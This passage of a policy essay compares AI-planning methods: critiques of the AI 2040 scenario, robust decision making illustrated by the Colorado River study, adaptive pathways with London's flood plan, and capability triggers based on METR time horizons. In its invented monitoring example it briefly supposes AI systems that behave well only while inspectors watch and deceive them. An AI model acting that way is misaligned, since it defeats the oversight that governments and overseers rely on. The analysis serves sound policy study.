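Friedman replies that two countries can fear the same danger and still fail to agree on who gives up what. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese leaders might also understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

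Kokotajlo answers that the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and that China is probably getting the algorithms anyway because American companies have poor security. Sharing the research would therefore be a smaller concession for Washington, but the offer would also be worth less to Beijing, which could already steal the research.

Friedman thinks AI 2040 simplifies American politics just as much. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts can block seizures of property, and the Senate must approve formal treaties. A president who wins an election on AI still has to deal with all of them. Other governments would have demands too, including Taiwan, the Netherlands and the two countries chosen to host the data centres.

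A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that none of the five plans has the government simply take over the AI companies, and argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would hardly leave it in private hands. The omission is a serious gap, because voters who dislike AI companies might prefer a takeover to a complicated agreement with China.

The agreement also lacks detail. If Chinese inspectors think an American training run is dangerous and the Americans disagree, nobody has the authority to decide. Kokotajlo expects governments to argue, bargain and threaten, at least at first, and hopes that a more formal process will develop. The authors considered adding more structure but decided against it because they thought openness alone would be a large improvement.

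Critics find this alarming because each country would have put some of its most valuable property within its rival's reach. Experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman adds that a false alarm would tempt each side to act first.

AI 2040 is more detailed on the subjects it had models for. Its citizens' dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, yet it gives no rule for settling a dispute between Washington and Beijing. A reader could easily take the precise dividend as a sign that the politics had been worked out just as carefully. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead wrote a proposal for an international agreement, without a story around it. The agreement would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Missing obligations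 are easier to see in that format.

Another criticism is that the optimism is selective. AI 2040 includes some bad events for realism and leaves out others, so readers cannot tell hopes from expectations. The handover to AIs in 2040 is an obvious example. A consultant whom the group had paid to find faults in the scenario wanted a much slower handover and advised removing all the dates after the agreement starts.

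Kokotajlo accepts that the team could have been clearer. He told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. For instance, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans because the team expects that to happen, though its members would prefer equal payments in the long run. Plan A allows the pause to continue as long as alignment remains unsolved, but the title *AI 2040*, like *AI 2027*, draws attention to a single year.

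Friedman would start with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. Kokotajlo wants to begin with American regulation, which brings their positions somewhat closer.

### Five futures, or eight

*AI 2040* compares five plans, but all of them begin in a world where superintelligence is close. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few useful inventions by the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. A set of contrasting scenarios can cover uncertainty about whether superintelligence is close.

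The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios. The Centre consulted outside experts and used morphological analysis, in which planners list the main uncertainties, write down several possible values for each and look for consistent combinations. It built the scenarios around whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and whether one organisation dominates or many compete. They include a plateau, a market takeover by large companies, competition between countries and a rapid takeoff. Each has two possible endings.

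RAND's eight AGI futures, published in 2025, are mainly about international power. They differ in how concentrated AGI development is and in whether the United States, its rivals or neither benefits. RAND concluded that concentration matters a great deal. If a few organisations control AGI, one country could gain a large advantage, whereas wider access would give power to many governments and private groups. This conclusion follows partly from RAND's decision to use concentration to distinguish the futures.

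The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in three groups, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, how many jobs it replaces and how well countries cooperate.

Sets like these are most useful when a policy does well in one future and badly in another. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They look attractive if the main danger is one company controlling AI, but risky if the main danger is criminals misusing it. The centre concludes that countries can keep the benefits of openness if they also build strong defences. An official who had read only a story about a monopoly, or only one about terrorism, would probably have missed either the risks of open models or their benefits.

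### What a small set leaves out

Five scenarios can cover only a small part of what might happen. If a planner considers five uncertainties and allows three values for each, there are 243 combinations (3⁵). Five scenarios would cover about 2% of them, although some of the combinations make no sense.

Plan A shows how a missing case can matter. Under the Centre for Future Generations' two questions, Plan A and a world where AI research has hit technical limits both count as gradual progress with many competing developers. The two worlds would look alike for years, but if the agreement in Plan A collapsed, progress there could suddenly become very fast. A ministry that had prepared only for technical limits would have no plan for that acceleration.

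Different sets of scenarios may also leave out the same cases. The Centre for Future Generations consulted other scenario projects, including the *AI 2027* team, while writing its own scenarios. This was a sensible way to find ideas, but it makes agreement between the two projects weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Tetlock's experts gave too much weight to outcomes they had imagined in many versions, and readers of a scenario set can do the same. The British set has five scenarios but only three rates of progress, so anyone who treats all five scenarios as equally likely will give at least one rate more weight than another.

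Advice that suits every future is often too vague to use. The Centre for Future Generations recommends resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, information and institutions, but a finance minister could not tell from this which of the four to fund first or what to cut to pay for it. Kokotajlo makes a more specific suggestion, that AI companies could be required to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. The split may be wrong, but a company would know whether it was obeying the rule, and an economist could estimate the cost.

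Planners could get more from both kinds of scenario by combining them. They could ask how a rule as specific as the 80% limit would work in each of the British government's five futures. If progress slows, the rule might hold back useful research for little gain in safety. If progress takes off, 20% of a much larger supply of computers might still be enough for a dangerous acceleration, so the limit would have to tighten as the supply grew. A small team could test one rule against five futures in a week, but would need a computer to test 20 rules against several hundred futures.

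## Robust decision making: testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM) uses computers to test policies against a large number of possible futures, much as a planner tests them against five written scenarios. It lets people choose a policy without first agreeing on which future to expect.

### An argument about war models

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND. In the early 1980s RAND worked extensively on computer simulations of combat, though some of its researchers distrusted them. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces the two sides had, so the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insights from a model whose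 predictions nobody trusted.

The researchers who developed RDM came to think that predictive accuracy was the wrong test for a model. A model that can't predict a war might still show that a fleet would be in trouble if the enemy's missiles worked better than expected, which would help an admiral decide which ships to send.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned this idea into a method for long-term policy. They argued that any small number of stories about the future is bound to be wrong, and that a policy designed for the best guess may fail if something else happens. They proposed computing hundreds to millions of scenarios, hoping that one would be close enough to the real future to test a policy fairly. They wanted a robust policy rather than the best one for a single forecast, and one that would hold up even when people with different values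 judged the results.

The method divides the work between people and computers. People are good at inventing policies but tend to ignore facts that count against the ones they favour, so the computer searches for futures in which those policies fail.

Lempert and his co-authors tried this on the question of how to keep the world economy growing through the 21st century without ruining the environment. RAND experts stood in for the people who would have a say in such a decision. None of the fixed policies they tested did well in every future. The most robust policy set a near-term environmental target and relaxed it if meeting it became too expensive. They then looked for the futures in which even this policy did badly.

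### The steps

An RDM analysis starts with four lists. A government considering licensing large AI training runs, for example, would list the actions it could take, the uncertainties it can't control (such as how fast AI improves), the results it cares about (such as accidents and economic growth) and the relationships that connect the other three. The relationships usually take the form of a simulation model.

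The analysts then choose many values for the uncertain inputs. Each combination of values is one future, and they run every policy in every future, so 20 policies and 500 futures require 10,000 runs. In RDM, analysts start with the policies and ask which assumptions would make each one fail, whereas in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis people agree on the assumptions first and then calculate which policy is best.

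To compare policies, analysts often calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. If the best policy would have scored 10 and the chosen one scored 6, the regret is 4. Every policy may do badly in a terrible future, and regret shows whether a different choice would have helped. Analysts can also use a fixed standard, such as whether a reservoir stays above a certain level.

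Next comes scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a simple description of the futures where a policy fails. For a water company, it might be "rainfall is at least 10% below average and demand grows by more than 1% a year". Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, defines the two main measures of how good such a description is:

- Coverage is the share of all the failures that fit the description.
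- Density is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the policy fails.

A description should also be short, because an official will struggle to remember or watch for ten conditions at once.

These aims conflict. The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses 882 runs, of which 89 were cases of interest, meaning they had the kind of outcome the analysts wanted to explain. The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a slice off the range of one input, so that cases of interest make up a higher share of the runs that remain. In the tutorial, the first description it found fitted 45 runs, all of them cases of interest. This gave it a density of 100% but a coverage of only 51% (45 of 89), and it set conditions on six inputs. A description that fitted all 882 runs would have 100% coverage and a density of about 10%.

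A density of 100% means that the policy failed in every run the analysts included where the conditions held, not that it is certain to fail when they hold in the real world. *Scenario discovery*, a guide to the technique, recommends repeating the search on different samples of the runs to see whether the same conditions come up, and checking whether any of them could have appeared by chance.

The analysts then revise the policy. They can add measures that limit the damage when the dangerous conditions arise, or that make those conditions less likely. They test the new version the same way, often adding new futures.

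### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In an early application, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise clean technology. Textbook economics favours the tax, but a tax alone may not get a new technology started if everyone waits for someone else to try it first. Economists disagreed about how important this problem was, and people's views on subsidies also depended on what they thought governments should do.

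The researchers built a model in which many simulated businesses choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses have different preferences, learn from one another and don't know exactly how well a new technology will work. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search program looked for combinations of values that were as different from one another as possible but still reproduced the growth and energy use of the previous 50 years. It produced 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten.

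Robalino and Lempert compared four policies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax rose each year but fell back to its starting level in a recession, because they assumed no government would keep it high. The subsidy ended once the technology had gained enough market share, or had failed to reach a minimum share by a deadline. They measured regret in lost world economic output.

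Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone were consistently worse than using the tax, either alone or combined with subsidies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise the combination did best. Wrongly choosing the combination cost only a little more than the best policy, while wrongly choosing the tax alone cost a lot more.

The researchers then drew a chart with the probability of serious climate damage on one axis and the probability that new technologies would spread with difficulty on the other. Anyone with an estimate of both probabilities could find the better policy on the chart. The combination was the better policy across most of the chart, so people with quite different estimates could choose the same policy.

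This comparison used only a few of the 30 inputs. To see whether the others might change the result, the researchers ran a computer search for counterexamples during most of the time they spent writing the paper, and it found none. But the search covered only futures the model could produce. The researchers also didn't examine whether a later parliament would keep rules made by an earlier one, and they gave no government a detailed plan.

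### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between a group of four upstream states and a group of three downstream ones (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). A later treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's big dams, began a study of the next 50 years. After a pilot project with RAND, the bureau decided to use RDM for much of the analysis.

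The team combined many possible patterns of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. Some flows came from historical records, some from evidence of the distant past and some from climate models. The bureau's existing simulation of the river and its 12 main reservoirs calculated month by month what would happen in each future until 2060.

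Two of the tests received most of the attention. One was whether the upstream states would let through an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year over any ten years. The other was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would stay above 1,000 feet.

Under existing management, the downstream states were in trouble if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Similar conditions appear in the historical record. The upstream states had problems only in projections where the river's flow declined. Simulating 23,508 futures showed how long and severe a drought the system could not withstand, and provided a way to test remedies. The underlying shortfall was clear without the simulation, because an average flow of 15 million is less than the 16.5 million promised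 to the states and Mexico.

The states and other participants assembled four packages of measures, including conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. One package contained nearly every measure, and another contained only those shared by the other two. In each simulated future, managers started the next project on the package's list when reservoir levels or river flows fell too low. In futures with declining supplies, the two most effective packages cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that gave more weight to the environment cost about $5 billion a year but protected Lake Mead less well.

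Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, later measured regret as the extra water the region would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Continuing as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once did badly in wet ones. Packages of measures that grew as conditions worsened avoided most of both problems, but still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river was as high as about 30%, the measures studied would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

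### What the river's managers did with it

Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, reported that conserving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater helped consistently. The bureau and the states went on to develop the measures with the least regret. It's hard to say how much of this was due to RDM, because saving water is an obvious response to a shortage and the states might have done it anyway.

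The clearest change was in the bureau's own planning. The bureau kept developing such methods after the 2012 study, as Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022) describe in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*. It then used them for a major decision about the operating rules for the river's two largest reservoirs. The existing rules were due to expire after 2026, and in January of that year the bureau published a draft analysis of the alternatives. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it judged each alternative by how well it met its goals across a broad range of river flows, and by which flows would probably cause it to fail. The bureau chose this over an analysis based on probabilities partly because planning for the wrong future can make decisions needlessly expensive or austere. In comments published by Audubon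 (2026), a coalition of conservation groups called the draft an important step forward because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover.

The analysis did not produce an agreement. The Bureau of Reclamation worked with people throughout the basin for two and a half years to develop the alternatives, according to its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). But in June, during the river's worst water year on record, Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that the states were deadlocked and that the bureau would impose a ten-year plan if they could not agree. On 21 August the Interior Department (2026), the bureau's parent agency, issued a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations, along with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. Von Kaenel (2026) reported in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts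 as reservoirs hit record lows* that the government made the downstream states bear the immediate cuts, which could lead to a legal fight between states.

RDM analysts tend to recommend adaptable plans, such as a broad framework with short-term rules inside it. But a government might issue the same kind of plan if it needed to act quickly and hoped the states would still reach a deal, so we can't credit RDM with it.

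RDM is meant to help when people disagree about the future. The Colorado River states also disagreed about who should give up water, and any water one state keeps is unavailable to the others. Simulations can show each state what it would lose under every plan, but they can't persuade it to accept the loss. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) also warned that even "large and unprecedented reductions" might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures, so for those futures there may have been no good plan to find.

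### An invented AI example

Suppose a government can wait, impose strict limits on AI now, or monitor AI companies and impose limits if a warning sign appears. To keep the arithmetic simple, there are only three possible futures: AI progresses slowly, progresses fast and is safe, or progresses fast and is dangerous. The table gives an invented payoff for each combination of policy and future, with the regret in brackets.

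| Policy | Slow | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | −40 (40) | 40 |
| Strict limits | 2 (8) | −4 (12) | 0 (0) | 12 |
| Monitor with a trigger | 8 (2) | 5 (3) | −10 (10) | 10 |

Waiting is the best policy in both safe futures but disastrous in the dangerous one. Strict limits avoid the disaster but lose most of the benefits of AI. Monitoring isn't the best policy in any of the futures, but it is never more than 10 points behind the best, so it has the lowest maximum regret.

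We can also ask how likely the dangerous future would have to be for each policy to have the highest expected value. Call that probability *p*, and suppose that the two safe futures are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- Waiting: 9 − 49*p*
- Monitoring: 6.5 − 16.5*p*
- Strict limits: −1 + *p*

If the two safe futures are equally likely, waiting has the highest expected value when *p* is below about 8%, monitoring when it is between 8% and 43%, and strict limits when it is higher. A minister who puts the danger at 10% and an adviser who puts it at 40% can therefore both support monitoring. If *p* is between 10% and 37%, monitoring has the highest expected value however the remaining probability is divided between the two safe futures.

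Now suppose monitoring doesn't work, perhaps because the warning comes too late or because the AI systems behave well only while inspectors are watching. Monitoring's payoff in the dangerous future falls from −10 to −35, and its maximum regret rises from 10 to 35. Strict limits now have the lowest maximum regret, at 12.

The expected values change just as much. Waiting is now best if the probability of danger is below 20%, and strict limits are best above that. Monitoring isn't best at any probability. The minister and the adviser no longer agree.

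### Which futures get in

One of the nine numbers reversed the recommendation. An analyst who hadn't considered that monitoring might fail would have recommended it with some confidence, and testing it against thousands more futures in which it worked would not have revealed the mistake.

Real studies have the same weakness. Robalino and Lempert capped how fast technologies could spread in their model at the fastest rate in the historical record. This was a sensible way to exclude absurd futures, but in a study of AI, a similar rule might also exclude the sudden acceleration people worry about most. Without any rule, the study would include almost any future.

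RDM's proponents reply that analysts should include the futures each side believes in, then have a computer search for cases that would overturn their conclusion. They can also point out that every method depends on assumptions, and that in RDM critics can at least see them, change them and run the analysis again. This is a good answer when the model already contains the relevant input, but a computer can't vary an input that nobody has included. If analysts build the model on the assumption that inspectors can detect danger, no search will turn up a future in which AI systems deceive the inspectors. A person might think of that future, for example in one of RAND's crisis games, and analysts could then add it. The proponents also accept that they don't yet know when two teams that start by describing a problem differently will reach the same answer.

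### The influence of extreme cases

An official might keep both versions of the dangerous future, one in which monitoring works and one in which it fails. Strict limits would still have the lowest maximum regret, even if monitoring had only a one in a million chance of failing, because maximum regret doesn't depend on probability.

Comparing policies by expected value leads to a very different conclusion. If there is a 20% chance of danger, monitoring is the best policy unless it is more than 80% likely to fail when the danger arrives. If the chance of danger is 10% or 30%, monitoring is best as long as its chance of failing is below 30%. A government that minimized maximum regret could give up most of the benefits of AI to protect itself against a very unlikely failure.

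An option nobody wants can also change how other policies rank by maximum regret. If we add a complete shutdown of AI to the original table, with payoffs of −20, −25 and 5, its maximum regret is 33, so nobody would choose it. But it does slightly better than strict limits in the dangerous future, which raises the regret of monitoring there from 10 to 15. The maximum regret of strict limits stays at 12, so they now beat monitoring, although neither policy's payoffs have changed.

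Proponents reply that RDM doesn't depend on maximum regret. Analysts more often count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below an acceptable level, so one extreme case can't decide the result. If the acceptable level is 10, monitoring passes in all three of the original futures, and the other two policies each pass in two.

The result of counting futures also depends on how finely the analysts divide them. With two versions of the dangerous future, monitoring and strict limits each pass in three futures out of four. If somebody adds another version of it in which monitoring fails, strict limits pass in four futures out of five and monitoring in only three, even though the danger is no more likely than before. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake.

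A better reply is that analysts can bring probabilities back at the end, as Robalino and Lempert did with their chart. They can do this without agreeing on one probability, by showing how far it could move before the choice changes and leaving people to decide whether they are near that point. If informed people's estimates fall on both sides of it, analysts using RDM have found the question those people need to settle. In the AI example, that would be whether monitoring works, so the government might learn more by testing its inspectors than by commissioning another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

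### Building a model of AI

The Colorado analysts had long records of the river's flow and a simulation that the river's managers already used. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI policies affect the world. The *AI 2027* team's model produces dates for AI milestones, but it can't be used to estimate how many accidents a licensing law would prevent or how companies would respond to it. The payoffs in the table above are guesses, and more elaborate guesses would not necessarily be better.

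RDM's proponents say that a model can be useful without predicting accurately. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that the purpose is to make better decisions, and that searching for predictions can itself be dangerous. An analyst who can't tell which of several models is right can test a policy in all of them. For example, a law that worked under all six of titotal's curves for AI progress would be a good candidate whichever curve was correct.

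Some RDM studies have used simple, purpose-built models. In 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez used one to examine how clean technology might spread from rich countries to poorer ones. He compared seven policies across 12 versions of the climate and 300 sets of assumptions about technology, or 3,600 futures in all. No policy worked in all of them. In most of the futures in which poorer countries had difficulty adopting foreign technology, no policy could meet both the climate target and the limit on costs. Even if the model is rough, this result gives governments good reason to find out how easily the technology transfers before relying on any of the seven policies.

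Building models also takes time and money, so many organisations can't use RDM. AI may help. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT plain-language descriptions of two planning problems, one about pollution in a lake and one about a wind-power company selling electricity. After a few rounds of human correction, it produced acceptable programs that analysts could run in standard RDM software. The lake problem is a well-known textbook case, so the researchers also chose the electricity problem, which earlier studies had modelled in different ways. An AI ministry could use this approach to get a first model quickly, but it would still have no data to show whether AI companies behave as the model assumes.

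RDM is therefore more promising for narrow AI decisions than for broad ones. A government deciding how many inspectors to train could estimate how long training takes, how many companies it would have to inspect and how quickly that number might grow. It could then simulate a few hundred combinations of these estimates and see which ones would leave it short of inspectors. Choosing between strict limits on advanced AI and no limits depends on how much harm the technology would do, and estimates of that differ so much that the results of a simulation would mostly reflect its builders' beliefs.

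### Use in AI policy, and evidence of better results

Most well-known applications of RDM are about water, climate and energy. *Scenario discovery* lists studies of coastal flooding, water supply and emissions, but none of AI policy. Pilditch comes closer, suggesting that people who ask AI tools for advice on a decision should question and evaluate those tools differently depending on the kind of uncertainty in the problem. But Pilditch doesn't test a particular AI policy across a set of computed futures.

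We also have little evidence that RDM leads to better results in the fields where people use it. In the fishery experiment by Gong and colleagues, people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often, but they weren't managing a real fishery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate scenario discovery. Such studies can show whether people understand the scenarios and find them helpful, but not whether a city that used RDM has fewer water shortages ten years later. RDM's developers agree that it needs much more evaluation.

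The method has spread anyway. An alliance of ten large American water utilities recommends RDM and similar methods as best practice, and four neighbouring cities in North Carolina, including Raleigh and Durham, have used a version of it to coordinate their water plans. This shows that experienced managers consider the method worth their time, but not that their plans worked better. Even if the plans did work better, the reason could be that utilities that can afford such an analysis are better run in the first place.

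Researchers could test RDM without waiting decades by applying it to past decisions. They could give two teams the information a water utility had in 2000 and ask one to choose a plan using RDM and the other to use an ordinary forecast. They would then calculate how each plan would have performed under the weather and demand of the next 25 years. Because the teams would know roughly what had happened since 2000, the researchers would need to disguise the location. They would also need to repeat the test with many utilities to tell skill from luck.

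## Adaptive pathways: deciding in advance when to change course

In the invented comparison of AI policies, monitoring with a trigger had the lowest maximum regret, but only if the warning came in time. Adaptive pathways is a method for designing such policies. Planners decide in advance what would make them switch from one action to the next, without having to agree on when that will happen.

### The map

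Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed the method for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). They start from the idea that most actions eventually stop being good enough. A dike that protects a town today won't protect it once the sea has risen far enough. They call the condition at which an action fails a tipping point, and they call the date it is reached the action's "sell-by date". The date depends on the scenario, and a rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, but no sooner than 40 and no later than 60".

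Planners then draw the actions as lines on a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line ends at the action's tipping point, and stations show where planners can change to another line. In the simplest example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five more years. Action C would last the century in every scenario except one, so planners who choose it must be ready to switch to another action. A scorecard next to the map lists the costs and side effects of each route.

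Planners watch signposts, which are measurable quantities such as sea level, to know when to change course. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which planners start a prepared action. It has to come before the tipping point because most actions take time to put in place.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that existing management would be adequate for about 30 years and that small improvements would add another ten. After that, the government could raise the lake's water level or farmers could switch to crops that tolerate drought and salt, among other options. People who trusted government, people who put nature first and people who trusted markets preferred different routes, but all could accept using water more efficiently as a first step. Meanwhile, planning rules could keep open the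 option of raising the lake.

A sell-by date depends on what people count as failure. The 30-year estimate assumed that a water shortage was acceptable only once a century. If the Dutch accepted one every ten years, existing management would last about 50 years. Politicians sometimes prefer to keep such targets vague, which makes the sell-by date impossible to calculate. Much of the analysis also relied on expert judgement, and Haasnoot and colleagues offered it as an illustration.

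### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK's Environment Agency published in 2012, is the best-known real example. It covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers, including the Thames Barrier in east London, which closes to keep out storm tides. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often, leaving less time for maintenance.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century, including improving the existing barrier, building a new one at either of two sites downstream, and letting storm water flood four areas of marsh. The agency does not have to choose until 2040. Until then it needs the right to use land for every option, because London is short of land and somebody could build on the site of a future barrier. It also plans to raise the walls in stages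 to fixed heights, though the deadlines may move if the sea rises faster than expected.

Some measures give planners more time. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, from 2035 the agency will stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will make it last longer. This increases the risk of flooding in parts of west London, so those areas will need other protection.

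The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, population and habitat. It reviewed them in 2016 and 2021 and updated the plan in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the main changes.

| Decision or deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
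| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |

Sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated, but *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that it was still within what the original plan had anticipated, so the barrier's 2070 date did not change. The agency moved the decision forward by ten years because planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed for. The upstream date moved because better climate models showed a greater risk of flooding. The review therefore corrected the estimates of both flood risk and planning time, and monitoring the sea alone would not have revealed the error in planning time.

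This is good evidence that an organisation can keep an adaptive plan going for more than a decade and revise it before a deadline passes. It does not show that London will be safer than under an ordinary plan. The account comes mostly from the agency, and the most expensive decision has not yet been made. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works without a rival plan to compare it with.

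Sea level is also an unusually good signpost. It changes slowly, anyone can measure it, and planners know how high a wall each level requires. AI changes much faster and has no equivalent signpost.

### Where to put the trigger

One candidate signpost for AI is METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double more than 30 times between reviews held ten years apart.

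Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months and a response takes *L* months. By the time the response is ready, the capability will have doubled *L*/*D* times, so it will be 2^(*L*/*D*) times as large as when the work began. For the response to be ready just as the capability becomes dangerous, the work must begin at:

trigger = danger threshold × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of 160 hours, or four working weeks, and a government needs 18 months to set up an inspection system. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in 18 months, so the trigger is 160 divided by 32, or 5 hours. The table shows other cases.

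| Doubling time | 6-month response | 12-month response | 18-month response | 36-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 7 months | 88 hours | 49 hours | 27 hours | 4.5 hours |

A planner might reasonably have chosen the lower row. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though it noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. A government that relied on this figure would wait until models reached 27 hours. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, models would reach 160 hours only about nine months later, when the government's inspection system was half finished.

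Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A government that had set its trigger at 5 hours would have started acting about a year ago. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about 5 hours by January.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, five doublings would take 14.7 months instead of 18, and the response would be more than three months late.

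Governments will find it hard to act at five hours, when the danger still looks remote and may never arrive, but they can make this easier by splitting the response. Suppose drafting rules, hiring staff and testing equipment take the first 12 of the 18 months, and making companies comply takes the last six. The cheap preparation starts at five hours, but the expensive compliance stage can wait until 50. If progress stalls at 20 hours, the government has paid for some staff and a draft law but has not restricted anybody. Securing land along the Thames works the same way.

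### Can anyone read the gauge?

A trigger is useless if nobody can tell when AI has reached it. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A government that planned to act when the time horizon reached 27 hours could not have reliably told from these measurements whether it had. METR has since added longer tasks.

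The uncertainty was large even below 16 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching 160 hours would take almost 18 months from the low end of that range and less than five from the high end. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

The speed of AI progress is easier to measure than the current level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date of reaching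 a trigger by about four months. A cautious planner could divide the trigger by 2.3 and start when the measured horizon reaches about two hours instead of five.

Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model, skips some releases and publishes results only for public models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a government that relies on METR's chart has to add those six months to its lead time.

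The signpost may also measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

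A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. A government using the benchmark might therefore act 18 months early if the danger comes from AI doing real research, and even earlier if real-world ability is growing more slowly, as Naam argues. The benchmark is probably the better guide to dangers from well-defined tasks, such as breaking into computers, so planners have to decide which danger concerns them before they choose what to monitor.

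### Company safety frameworks

AI companies already have plans with triggers. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. When tests show that a model has reached one of these levels, the company must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the frameworks with clear internal triggers, firm commitments and named decision-makers.

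Here too, triggers have to allow for lead time. A company can decide within a day not to release a model, so the trigger for that decision can be very close to the danger threshold. Making its computers secure enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service could take years, so that work needs a much earlier trigger.

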